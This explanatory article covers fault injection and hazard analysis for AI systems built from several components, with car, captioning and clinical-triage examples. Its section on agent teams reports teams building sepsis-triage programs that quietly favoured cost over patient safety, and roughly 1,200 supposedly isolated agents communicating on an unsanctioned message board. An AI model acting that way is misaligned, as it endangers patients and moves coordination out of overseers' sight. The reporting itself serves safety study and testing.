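# Fault Injection for Finding Failures in AI Systems Built from Several Components

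## Background: faults, failures and AI systems made of several parts

Fault injection means testing a system by deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the system behaves. Hardware engineers used it as early as the 1950s, software engineers took it up in the 1980s, and researchers now apply it to AI. It is especially useful for integrated AI systems, in which several AI components, often of different kinds, pass results to one another to do one task. A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a vision model, a planner or a language model. An integrated AI system can fail even if every component passed its own tests, because those tests rarely cover what a component does when another component gives it wrong input.

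### A missing car at a crossing

Consider a self-driving car at a junction without traffic lights. Its camera sends images to an object detector, a trained vision model that turns each image into a list of nearby vehicles and their positions. A planner uses the list to pick a gap in the traffic, and a controller works the throttle, brake and steering. If damage to the camera's image sensor blanks out part of every image, the detector may leave an approaching vehicle off its list. The planner could then pick a gap that does not exist, and the controller would accelerate into it and cause a collision. But if the missing vehicle is too far away to affect the planner's choice of gap, the same damage does no harm.

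Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both outcomes in a simulator. Their car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. The team corrupted the information passing from perception to control, for instance by deleting a vehicle, adding a false one or delaying the data. They ran 9,661 crossings with the corruption module on and 8,695 with it off. With the module off, roughly one crossing in a hundred ended in a collision. Deleting a vehicle from the data multiplied the odds of a collision by about five.

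The odds of a collision depended on which car the fault involved and how long the delay was. Deleting the first car in the stream or using it for a false detection raised the odds to six times the baseline. Doing the same with the third car lowered them to a quarter of the baseline, though at such low collision rates that figure can be based on only a handful of crashes. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to the layout of this one junction, which seems right, and the numbers should not be applied to other roads.

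In half of the test conditions, the simulator decided once per run whether to corrupt anything, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so about four in five of those runs contained no corruption. Collisions increased with this probability, as expected, from no measurable change at 1% or 5% to 8.5 times the baseline odds at 50%. But the other measure, the smallest distance to another vehicle, shrank almost as much at 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). Corruption in about 1% of runs can hardly explain so large a change, and the runs with the module on may have differed from the baseline in some other way. The collision figures are therefore safer to rely on.

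### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the car, the damaged sensor is the fault, the list with a vehicle missing is the error, and the collision is the failure. A fault can also lie dormant. For example, a dead patch on the sensor causes no error as long as that patch would capture only sky.

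Whether something is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the detector alone, a wrong list is a failure, because the list is the service the detector delivers. For the planner, the wrong list is an external fault. For the car as a whole, it is still only an error. Someone testing an integrated AI system draws the boundary around the whole system, so only wrong behaviour by the whole system counts as a failure.

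Many errors disappear before they affect the system's behaviour, which is known as masking. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons for this. The system may contain redundancy, by design or by luck, such as a radar that detects a vehicle the camera missed. The wrong value may also have no effect, because no later step needs it or because a correct value overwrites it first.

Recognising a failure can take judgement. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service may comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the specification itself contains the fault. With AI this comes up constantly. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, count a fluent text with the wrong meaning as a failure, and nobody can write a complete specification of correct meaning. Such a text is often a silent failure as well,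 one that gives no immediate signal such as an exception, a timeout or an alarm. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure, and keep "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. Nascimento and colleagues give the example of a processor damaged by overheating. A transient fault is temporary and hard to reproduce, as when electromagnetic interference flips a single bit of sensor data. An intermittent fault comes and goes irregularly. For example, a loose connection to a lidar (a laser range sensor) might fail only at certain temperatures. Intermittent faults are easy to miss in testing because the system works normally most of the time.

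### The main forms of integrated AI system

The simplest AI system with several components is a pipeline of trained models in a fixed order. A speech translator, for example, may consist of a speech recogniser, a translation model and a voice synthesiser. If the recogniser transcribes a word incorrectly, the error passes to the translation model and then to the synthesiser.

Other systems combine a learned component with search or hand-written rules. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to compare lines of play. The simulated car of Nascimento and colleagues also fits this pattern, at least in outline, because it applies a fixed rule for accepting gaps to whatever output it gets from perception.

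When a language model uses tools, the order of steps is not fixed in advance. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. An agent repeats this process in a loop, with the model choosing each action based on the results so far. A wrong tool result can therefore change the rest of the task as well as the next output. In a team of agents, several of these loops exchange messages. For example, one agent might plan, another write code and a third review it.

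Most research on injecting faults into AI does not start from these connections. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and sorted them into six layers, from the user-facing service, through the model and its software, to the hardware. This scheme works well for a single model and the software and hardware that support it, but it has no natural place for a planner that receives a bad list from a detector, or an agent that receives a bad message from another agent.

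### From circuit pins to live services

The earliest fault injection was physical. In the 1950s, engineers attached probes to the contacts of electronic parts to compile "fault dictionaries" for diagnosis, according to Wikipedia's *User:Amber-project.eu/Fault injection*, a survey chapter from the European research project AMBER. Later work tested safeguards, as in a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which covers more than 2,500 simulated hardware faults. Engineers applied these at the chip pins of a digital flight control system to assess how well it detected and recovered from faults. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes a Swedish rig in which two processors sat in a vacuum chamber, one directly under a radiation source. The other served as a reference for identifying which bits the radiation had flipped.

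In the late 1980s, researchers began to imitate hardware faults in software by overwriting a program's memory or registers while it ran. This needed no expensive equipment, and it could target applications and operating systems, which are hard to reach with hardware methods. Chips also had so many circuits by then that probing their pins no longer reached much of their internal activity.

*Software-implemented fault insertion* shows a drawback of the software method. In its tests on FTMP, a fault-tolerant computer, detection times for faults inserted by software showed no correlation with those for faults inserted in hardware. A hardware fault must produce an error before any mechanism can detect it, whereas the software version triggers the detection mechanisms at once. The crossing experiment also skipped this step by inserting the error directly. Deleting a vehicle from the list shows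 what follows from a missing vehicle, but not how often a damaged camera would lead to one.

Researchers then began to imitate software and communication faults as well as broken hardware. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys methods that deliberately insert programming faults to anticipate the worst that faulty software could do. Doctor, a University of Michigan tool from the 1990s, could lose, alter, duplicate or delay messages between computers.

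Internet companies brought the method to live services. Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switched off servers while customers were using them. Netflix chose this fault because the loss of a virtual server is the most common failure in a public cloud, according to an article in ACM Queue. It ran the tool during business hours, with engineers standing by, so that weaknesses would show up then rather than at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A companion tool, Latency Monkey, delayed the traffic between services. A long enough delay simulated a complete outage of a component for one service, while other services could still use that component. This practice grew into chaos engineering.

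### Related tests and what-if questions

Several other methods resemble fault injection. Fuzzing sends a program large numbers of malformed or random inputs, mostly to see whether it crashes. Mutation testing mainly evaluates a program's tests, by planting small mistakes in the code and checking whether the tests catch them. Adversarial testing looks for inputs an attacker could use to mislead a model, such as a subtly altered photograph. An ordinary benchmark measures how well a system does its tasks when no faults have been deliberately introduced. The boundaries between these methods and fault injection are loose. Yu and colleagues list mutation testing as a form of software fault injection, and they include simulated attacks among the faults a tester can inject into an AI service.

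Fault injection is one kind of what-if test. These tests examine what happens if a part behaves in a certain way, using analysis, simulation or a real run. The version that takes the least effort is a structured discussion on paper. The people who built the system go through its diagram and ask, at each connection, what the next component does if its input is late, empty or wrong. This requires no working system, but the answers are only as good as the builders' understanding, and the builders are likely to overlook surprising interactions.

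A simulation can produce results that contradict its builders' expectations, but it has limits. Hsueh and colleagues recommend simulation for the design phase and warn that it rests on simplified assumptions. Tests on a prototype or a working system avoid those assumptions and give more accurate results, but the faults are still artificial, and the tests cannot establish the time between failures in normal use. Testing a car also raises safety concerns. Nascimento and colleagues tested only in simulation because they judged fault injection in real traffic too risky.

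### The steps of a campaign

One injected fault, with a record of what followed, makes a single experiment. A planned series of them is a campaign, which usually goes in this order:

1. State the hazard. The tester writes down the outcome to avoid in a form that someone can measure, such as a collision with another vehicle.
2. Choose the faults. For each one the tester specifies what goes wrong, where, when, how strongly and for how long. Yu and colleagues advise starting from reports of past incidents.
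3. Inject them while the system does its normal task, and log whether each fault took effect. A scheduled fault may never reach the place where it should act.
4. Compare with baseline runs, which repeat the task under the same conditions without the fault. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, built the comparison into their hardware: a fault-free "golden node" ran the same program on the same data as the computer under test, and another computer compared their messages. This works if identical inputs always give identical outputs, which the team had confirmed in long runs without faults. Where chance plays a part, as it does with most language models, a single baseline run proves little and the tester needs many.
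5. Trace the cause, working back from the failure to the first point at which the faulty run departed from normal behaviour.
6. Repair the weakness. The right place may be a different component from the one that received the fault: a planner that brakes when a vehicle vanishes from the list may help more than a better camera.
7. Retest with the same fault, with related faults and with none. A planner that brakes too readily has traded one failure for another.
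8. Report the faults, the conditions and the results, including the faults that did no harm. Without those, a reader cannot tell a robust system from one that the tester barely disturbed.

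## Why combining AI components creates new failures

Suppose a system passes its input through three components in a row, and each gives the right output 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and any error makes the final result wrong, the system is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). This calculation shows how small error rates add up, but it is a poor prediction for a real system because components often fail on the same inputs, many errors do no harm, and the accuracy of a later component depends on what the earlier ones send it.

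The chance that all the components are right is the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Ordinary component tests do not measure these conditional probabilities because they use prepared inputs.

### Components that fail together

Correlated errors make a chain of components more reliable. If three components each fail on 5% of inputs, the chain is right 95% of the time when they all fail on the same inputs, and 85% of the time when no two fail on the same input. The 86% figure for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case.

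Correlation does damage when components are supposed to back each other up. Three independent components would all be wrong about once in 8,000 inputs, but if they share their weak spots, that could rise to once in 20. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that check the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

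p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the result is 0.5% for independent errors and can be as high as 5%.

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Some items were hard, but difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

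Using better models does not prevent correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, doing so lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

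Even a complete table of pairwise correlations can underestimate how often components fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All of them failed together on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Components can also fail together because they read the same bad data. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), an error in the input shared by a whole team of agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by 2 to 4.

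### Errors that disappear

Masking has the opposite effect and makes the 86% estimate too pessimistic. *MASIF* (2026) traced local errors in teams of agents. Of the 1,930 errors whose outcome the annotators could classify, the teams absorbed or repaired 72.2%, while 27.8% remained in the work. Sometimes the agent that made the error corrected it within a turn, and sometimes another agent compensated for it later.

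In a vehicle, much of the masking of upstream errors happens as new sensor data replaces the old. For this reason, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models the effect of an upstream error as a jump followed by exponential decay. The decay is an assumption rather than a finding. It is plausible for a camera that delivers many images a second, but less so for an agent, which may keep old tool results in its input.

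The multiplication also misleads within a single language model. People sometimes estimate the chance that a text of n words is flawless as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per word. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most slips, such as an odd synonym, have no effect on what follows, but a mistake in a key word can lead to a whole passage that is fluent and wrong. If only k of the n words are key, the chance of a serious error is at most k times their error rate, which can be far smaller than the 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ implied by the usual estimate.

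### A repair that causes an error

Some masking depends on two errors cancelling out. For example, a car's distance sensor might read 2 metres too far while its planner subtracts 2 metres from every reading. For an obstacle 10 metres away, the sensor reports 12 and the planner works with 10, which is correct. If an engineer then repairs the sensor, it reports 10, the planner works with 8, and the car stops 2 metres too early. If the sensor instead read 2 metres too near and the planner added 2 metres, the same repair would make the car stop 2 metres too late.

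This is a small example of entanglement, where the effect of changing one component depends on the state of another. Repairing only the sensor or removing only the subtraction makes the car worse, but doing both leaves its accuracy unchanged. Testing the sensor separately would not reveal the problem, because the sensor fails its test while the car works and passes only after the repair that makes the car worse.

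If engineers train a planner on recordings from the faulty sensor, the planner can learn to subtract the error, and this correction won't appear in the code.

Replacing a language model carries a similar risk. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined pipelines in which a language model grades how relevant documents are to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the reference grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly. A later component that had worked well on those cases would now receive incorrect grades, even though the newer model was more accurate overall.

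### The image-captioning study

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied these effects in a working system that captioned photographs. Its three components were trained separately. A visual detector listed words for the objects and activities in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned the words into 500 candidate sentences. A reranker then compared the candidates with the image and chose one.

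The team ran the system on 1,000 images and paid crowd workers to rate the captions. Only 57.8% of the images got a caption that most raters found satisfactory. Other workers then corrected the output of one component at a time. They added and removed words on the detector's list, removed candidate sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The team put each corrected output back into the running system and had the new captions rated. This method reverses fault injection by replacing wrong values with correct ones.

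Correcting the detector raised the share of satisfactory captions to 68.0%, a relative gain of 18%. Correcting the language model raised it to 59.3%, a relative gain of 3%, and correcting the reranker raised it to 73.6%, a relative gain of 27%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9% and cost $1,850 in total.

The designers had expected that improving the detector would help most. But the reranker had two advantages in this test. It came last, so no later component could spoil its output, and the people who picked the best caption used much the same judgement as the people who rated it. Ordinary improvements to the reranker would probably gain less than 27%. Ordinary improvements to the other components would probably also gain less than the test showed, because the corrections stood in for nearly perfect versions of them.

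Nushi and colleagues identify three properties of such systems. One is that quality is continuous. A caption can name the right objects but the wrong activity, or be accurate but leave out most of the scene. Every component may be partly right, so there is often no single step where a correct result became wrong.

Entanglement also makes it hard to tell which component caused a failure. The system captioned one picture of a cake by saying that a blender was sitting on top of the cake. The detector wrongly listed a blender, though with a low confidence score of 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. A better result from any one of the three components might have prevented the caption.

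The third property is non-monotonic error, which means that improving a component can make the system worse. In one example, the caption for a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses placed the bear on top of a computer that did not exist. After workers corrected the detector's list, the new caption was worse because it added a person wearing the glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to teddy bears in glasses, so it produced a more ordinary but less accurate sentence from the accurate list.

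This effect was small on average. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, and correcting objects and activities together gave 68.0%, slightly less than the 69.1% from correcting objects alone. These differences are about ten images in a thousand and could be chance. The gains from correcting each of the three components separately also add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 from correcting all three together. The study's best evidence for entanglement therefore comes from individual captions, and an average can easily hide it.

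### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the later components whenever an earlier one changes fixes some of these failures, but not all. It would fix the car with the repaired sensor, because a retrained planner would stop subtracting 2 metres. But in *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show that a change can improve one model on its own test and still make at least one downstream model worse, even after all the downstream models have been retrained. They call such a change a self-defeating improvement.

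Their analysis splits the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let v be the upstream model and w the downstream model trained on its output. Let w* be the best possible solution to the downstream task, w† the best possible downstream model given v's output, and w‡ the best one of the type the designers chose, such as a linear classifier. If L is the expected loss, then

L(w, v) − L(w*) = [L(w†, v) − L(w*)] + [L(w‡, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w‡, v)].

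An upstream improvement is self-defeating if it increases one of these brackets by more than it reduces the others:

- The opening bracket is the upstream error, the loss that remains even with an ideal downstream model. It grows if the improved upstream model discards information that the next model needs. For example, an image model might get better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would ruin a later model that identifies breeds.
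- The middle bracket is the approximation error. It grows if the new output is more accurate but the downstream model is too simple to exploit it, as when a straight line can no longer separate two classes.
- The last bracket is the estimation error. It grows if the downstream model could exploit the new output in principle but has too few training examples to learn how.

A system with two upstream models can also have a compatibility error. The downstream model may rely on those models making different mistakes, so if one becomes more like the other, the downstream model loses information it was using. This can happen even if the changed model becomes more accurate.

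Wu and colleagues then tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. A model compared the images from two cameras and estimated each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones. A fixed program converted the disparities into a 3D cloud of points, which separate detectors used to find cars and pedestrians. The team trained one version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version had a lower disparity error on the test data (1.21 against 1.28). The team trained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision in 3D, where higher is better.

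| Detector | With the original disparity model | With the improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The last of these detectors got worse in 3D and also when evaluated from above, where its score fell from 50.49 to 48.29. Randomness in training could explain drops of about one point, like those for the cars, but it less easily explains the drop of almost seven points for one pedestrian detector.

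Wu and colleagues think car and pedestrian detection got worse for different reasons. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. This is an upstream error, because the disparity score gave too much weight to accuracy at close range. The pedestrian test only counted people within 20 metres, so pedestrian detection should have improved. But the detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier.

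To check this, the team trained the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. The new disparity model then outperformed the old one, scoring 34.20 against 30.53 with Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. This supports the explanation, but the Point-RCNN score was still no better than the 34.42 that the original system scored with all the training data.

### What missing specifications change

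Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that engineers cannot predict such effects from what they know about each component because the components lack specifications. They contrast the captioning system with a tax program in which one module computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the tax return. For each module, a rule determines the correct output for any valid input. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income module. Fixing that fault cannot make the program less correct, although it may expose another bug that the fault had hidden.

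There is no such rule for captions, and engineers use machine learning because they cannot write one. They also accept that a trained model will sometimes be wrong. A detector with 90% accuracy can still be good, but nobody can deduce from that figure how good the captions will be. In the car with the faulty sensor, a written specification would at least settle which components have to change. If it requires the sensor to report true distances and the planner to use them unchanged, both components violate it and an engineer must repair both.

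Kästner and colleagues then qualify their argument by noting that ordinary software has a milder form of the same trouble, which software engineers call the feature interaction problem. In one of their examples, a plugin for the blogging program WordPress replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag and the forecast never appears, even though each plugin works as described. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of plugins, so their developers cannot consider every combination.

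Components of physical systems are even harder to specify separately. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window all affect the same air, so a complete specification of any one would have to include the layout of the house. Engineers still divide such systems into components because nobody can think about the whole at once. They reduce the resulting problems by isolating components, testing the assembled system and setting default rules for conflicts. For example, if several components of a car output different speeds, the car can use the lowest.

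These remedies also apply to learned components, but some work better than others. Once someone has found the conflict between the plugins, a rule that the weather plugin runs first will resolve it. No comparable rule exists for the teddy bear, because nobody can list the detector outputs that mislead the language model. Default rules, such as choosing the lowest speed, are more promising because they don't require anyone to predict the particular conflict.

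### Teams that are less safe than one agent

The caption and car-detection studies both used trained models in a fixed order. Combining agents can change their behaviour even when each is a copy of a model that does the task well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine. The team's project manager divided the work into eight modules and assigned each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

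In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the finished program showed which one its builders had favoured.

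The teams' programs were less safe than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the gaps for the other models were 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how the team did on another task.

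Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves to the others a problem it would have dealt with alone. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% does not show that they caused the gap.

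The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what changed. They made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any module, and had the manager write a safety document for everyone. With both measures, the sepsis teams returned to about the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All five models were from Anthropic, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

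Adding agents can reduce performance as well as safety. In *MonoScale* (2026), a system became unstable as its pool grew from three agents to ten, unless the router that distributed the tasks also updated its memory. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that removing the agent ranked highest by a leave-one-out test raised the success rate in 83% of the settings. Designers may also be wrong about which components can interact. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

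### How much of this is new?

Engineers knew long before language models that a system can fail even when each of its components works properly. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes Charles Perrow's argument that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any system with enough complexity and feedback loops. Perrow made this argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

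Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* explains how a system can fail even if engineers have formally verified every component. They may have overlooked a requirement or an interaction. Overlooked requirements often make sense only for the whole system. "No collisions", for instance, means nothing for a brake alone. An overlooked interaction can arise when components A and B together meet one requirement, A and C together meet another, and a failure in C disrupts how A and B work together. Rushby says this is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

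Most of the failures in this section fit that description. Masking, shared weaknesses and errors that cancel out all occur in systems without AI, and two lines of ordinary code are enough to cause the failure in the car with the faulty sensor. The blender on the cake is also a familiar kind of interaction fault, but no specification determines which component was wrong.

The argument that these failures are new is stronger when components learn. A trained model can adapt to another component's errors without anyone intending it, and whether retraining undoes the damage depends on the type of model and the amount of data. Hand-written modules have no real counterpart to the estimation error in the analysis by Wu and colleagues, because they do not depend on a training set that may be too small.

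Diffusion of responsibility is new in software because an ordinary module cannot notice a fault elsewhere and leave it to others. People often do this, so the problem is not new in organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on experiments from the 1960s about bystanders in emergencies and on research into the *Challenger* disaster.

For testers, the missing specification probably matters more than any of these novelties. The specification of a tax program lists the inputs that the deductions module must handle, and a tester can work through them. A planner trained on a detector's output has no such list, so the tester has to choose which wrong inputs to try and run the whole system to see what they do.

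## Deciding which faults to test

A tester can start from an outcome to avoid and work back to its possible causes, or start from the components and work forward to the effects of their faults. Four methods help with this: structured what-if sessions, failure mode and effects analysis, system-theoretic process analysis, and the study of incident records. Each tends to miss different faults, so it is usually worth using more than one.

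Suppose a doctors' practice uses a triage assistant. A patient types in symptoms, and a retrieval program finds the patient's record and relevant passages from medical guidelines. A language model then judges how urgent the case is, and a booking tool reserves an appointment. The outcome to avoid is that a patient who needs care today does not get it. To measure this, clinicians can label some test cases as urgent, and the tester can count how many of those end without a same-day appointment or a referral to emergency care.

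### What-if sessions

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a structured what-if session for a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer worked from a diagram of the service's tasks. For the task of obtaining the patient list, for example, the facilitators asked what would happen without the list and what would follow from that. The group identified 61 risks in two hours.

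A session on the triage assistant might produce this table:

| Deviation | Expected effect | Existing safeguard | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval finds no guideline | The model relies on what it learned in training and may underrate the case | An instruction to refer such cases to a nurse | Return an empty result for urgent and routine cases |
| Retrieval finds an outdated guideline | The model applies an old threshold for urgency | None | Replace the current passage with the previous version |
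| Retrieval returns another patient's record | The model overlooks a dangerous condition | The software compares patient numbers | Swap two records, with the comparison on and off |
| The model rates an urgent case as routine | The tool books an appointment in two weeks | A rule sends any mention of "chest pain" to a nurse | Lower the rating, in cases with and without those words |
| The booking tool replies too late | The model books twice or tells the patient that booking failed | The tool rejects duplicate bookings | Make the booking but delay the reply |
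| The booking tool reports success without booking | The patient waits for an appointment that does not exist | The practice's calendar sends a text message for each real booking | Return a success message and book nothing |

Each row gives the tester an injection point and a wrong value or event. The outdated guideline is an obvious candidate because nothing protects against it, but the other rows need tests too, since nobody knows yet whether their safeguards work. For example, the rule about chest pain might miss a patient who writes "a tight feeling across my ribs".

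One session will not find every risk. On the same day, Potts and colleagues ran a second session with a similar group of people, who used failure mode and effects analysis and produced 72 risks in six hours. Only 17 of the 61 risks from the what-if session had a full match in the second list, and another 11 had a partial match. The team estimated from this overlap that about 190 risks existed in total, of which the two groups had found about 110. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate assumes that the groups found risks independently, so if both tended to name the obvious ones, the true total is higher.

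Both groups also used the same diagram, which covered only tasks the service itself controlled. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services, but few of these risks appeared on either list. A diagram of the triage assistant that ended at the booking tool would have the same weakness, because it would leave out the nurse who reads the booking.

Mistakes by learned components can also be harder to anticipate. Kaestner warns in the university lecture slides *Risk and Planning for Mistakes* that people's mistakes are often predictable and close to the right answer, while a trained model can be wildly wrong. A group will easily think of a model rating an urgent case as routine, but is less likely to think of one ignoring every symptom typed after a list of medicines.

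### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records its effect on the whole system, a way to detect it and a possible remedy. In one of Kaestner's examples, a car's perception component fails to detect an object, which creates a risk of collision. A human driver might notice, and a second classifier could reduce the risk.

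This works well for ordinary software. The booking tool can time out, return data in the wrong format or change its interface without notice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists failure modes of this kind for AI, along with changes in the documents available for retrieval and organisational problems such as unclear rules for escalating a case.

Kaestner advises always suspecting that a trained model's prediction may be wrong, but notes that "wrong prediction" is a very coarse failure mode that may be impossible to break down further. In the triage assistant, it could mean ratings that are one level too low for everyone or too low only for pregnant patients, which call for different tests. The tester can at least divide wrong predictions by the size of the error, the patients affected and whether a later component could detect the error.

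FMEA also considers components one at a time and leaves out their interactions. For the car whose planner subtracted 2 metres to cancel the sensor's error, FMEA would list that error as a danger, even though fixing it alone made the car perform worse.

Hospital studies have compared FMEA results with real incidents. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams analysed how English hospitals used two antibiotics. The teams anticipated 13 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database from three years. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. These numbers are small and come from medicine, but omissions may be easy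 to overlook in any system because a flowchart shows what happens at each step, not what might fail to happen.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the losses to avoid and looks for commands that could lead to them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages, in which the controllers that give commands may be people, programs or language-model agents. For the triage assistant, they could go like this:

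1. Name the losses and the hazards that can lead to them. The loss is harm from late treatment, and the hazard is an urgent patient without same-day care.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The language model sends commands to the booking tool, the tool reports the result, and a nurse can overrule the model.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be missing when the situation requires it, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too short or too long.
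4. Find the loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why a controller might give the unsafe command or fail to give the right one.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the command, the type of problem, the context and the hazard. An example would be "the language model books too late when one same-day appointment is left, so an urgent patient gets no same-day care". This could happen if the model asks one more sensible question and another patient takes the appointment in the meantime. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists such cases, in which every component works properly, among the risks that STPA can reveal. FMEA would probably miss this case because no part has failed. Testers can check for it by delaying the booking request and filling the last appointment.

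*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and both the calendar and the email tool work as intended.

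The team first identified the people affected and what each of them valued, then defined a loss for each value. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and colleagues value prompt news, so a delay is also a loss. The team derived two requirements from these losses. Emails must leave out private details unless the user agrees, and the agent must notify every participant after each change. A tester can use such requirements to choose faults, such as dropping one of the emails.

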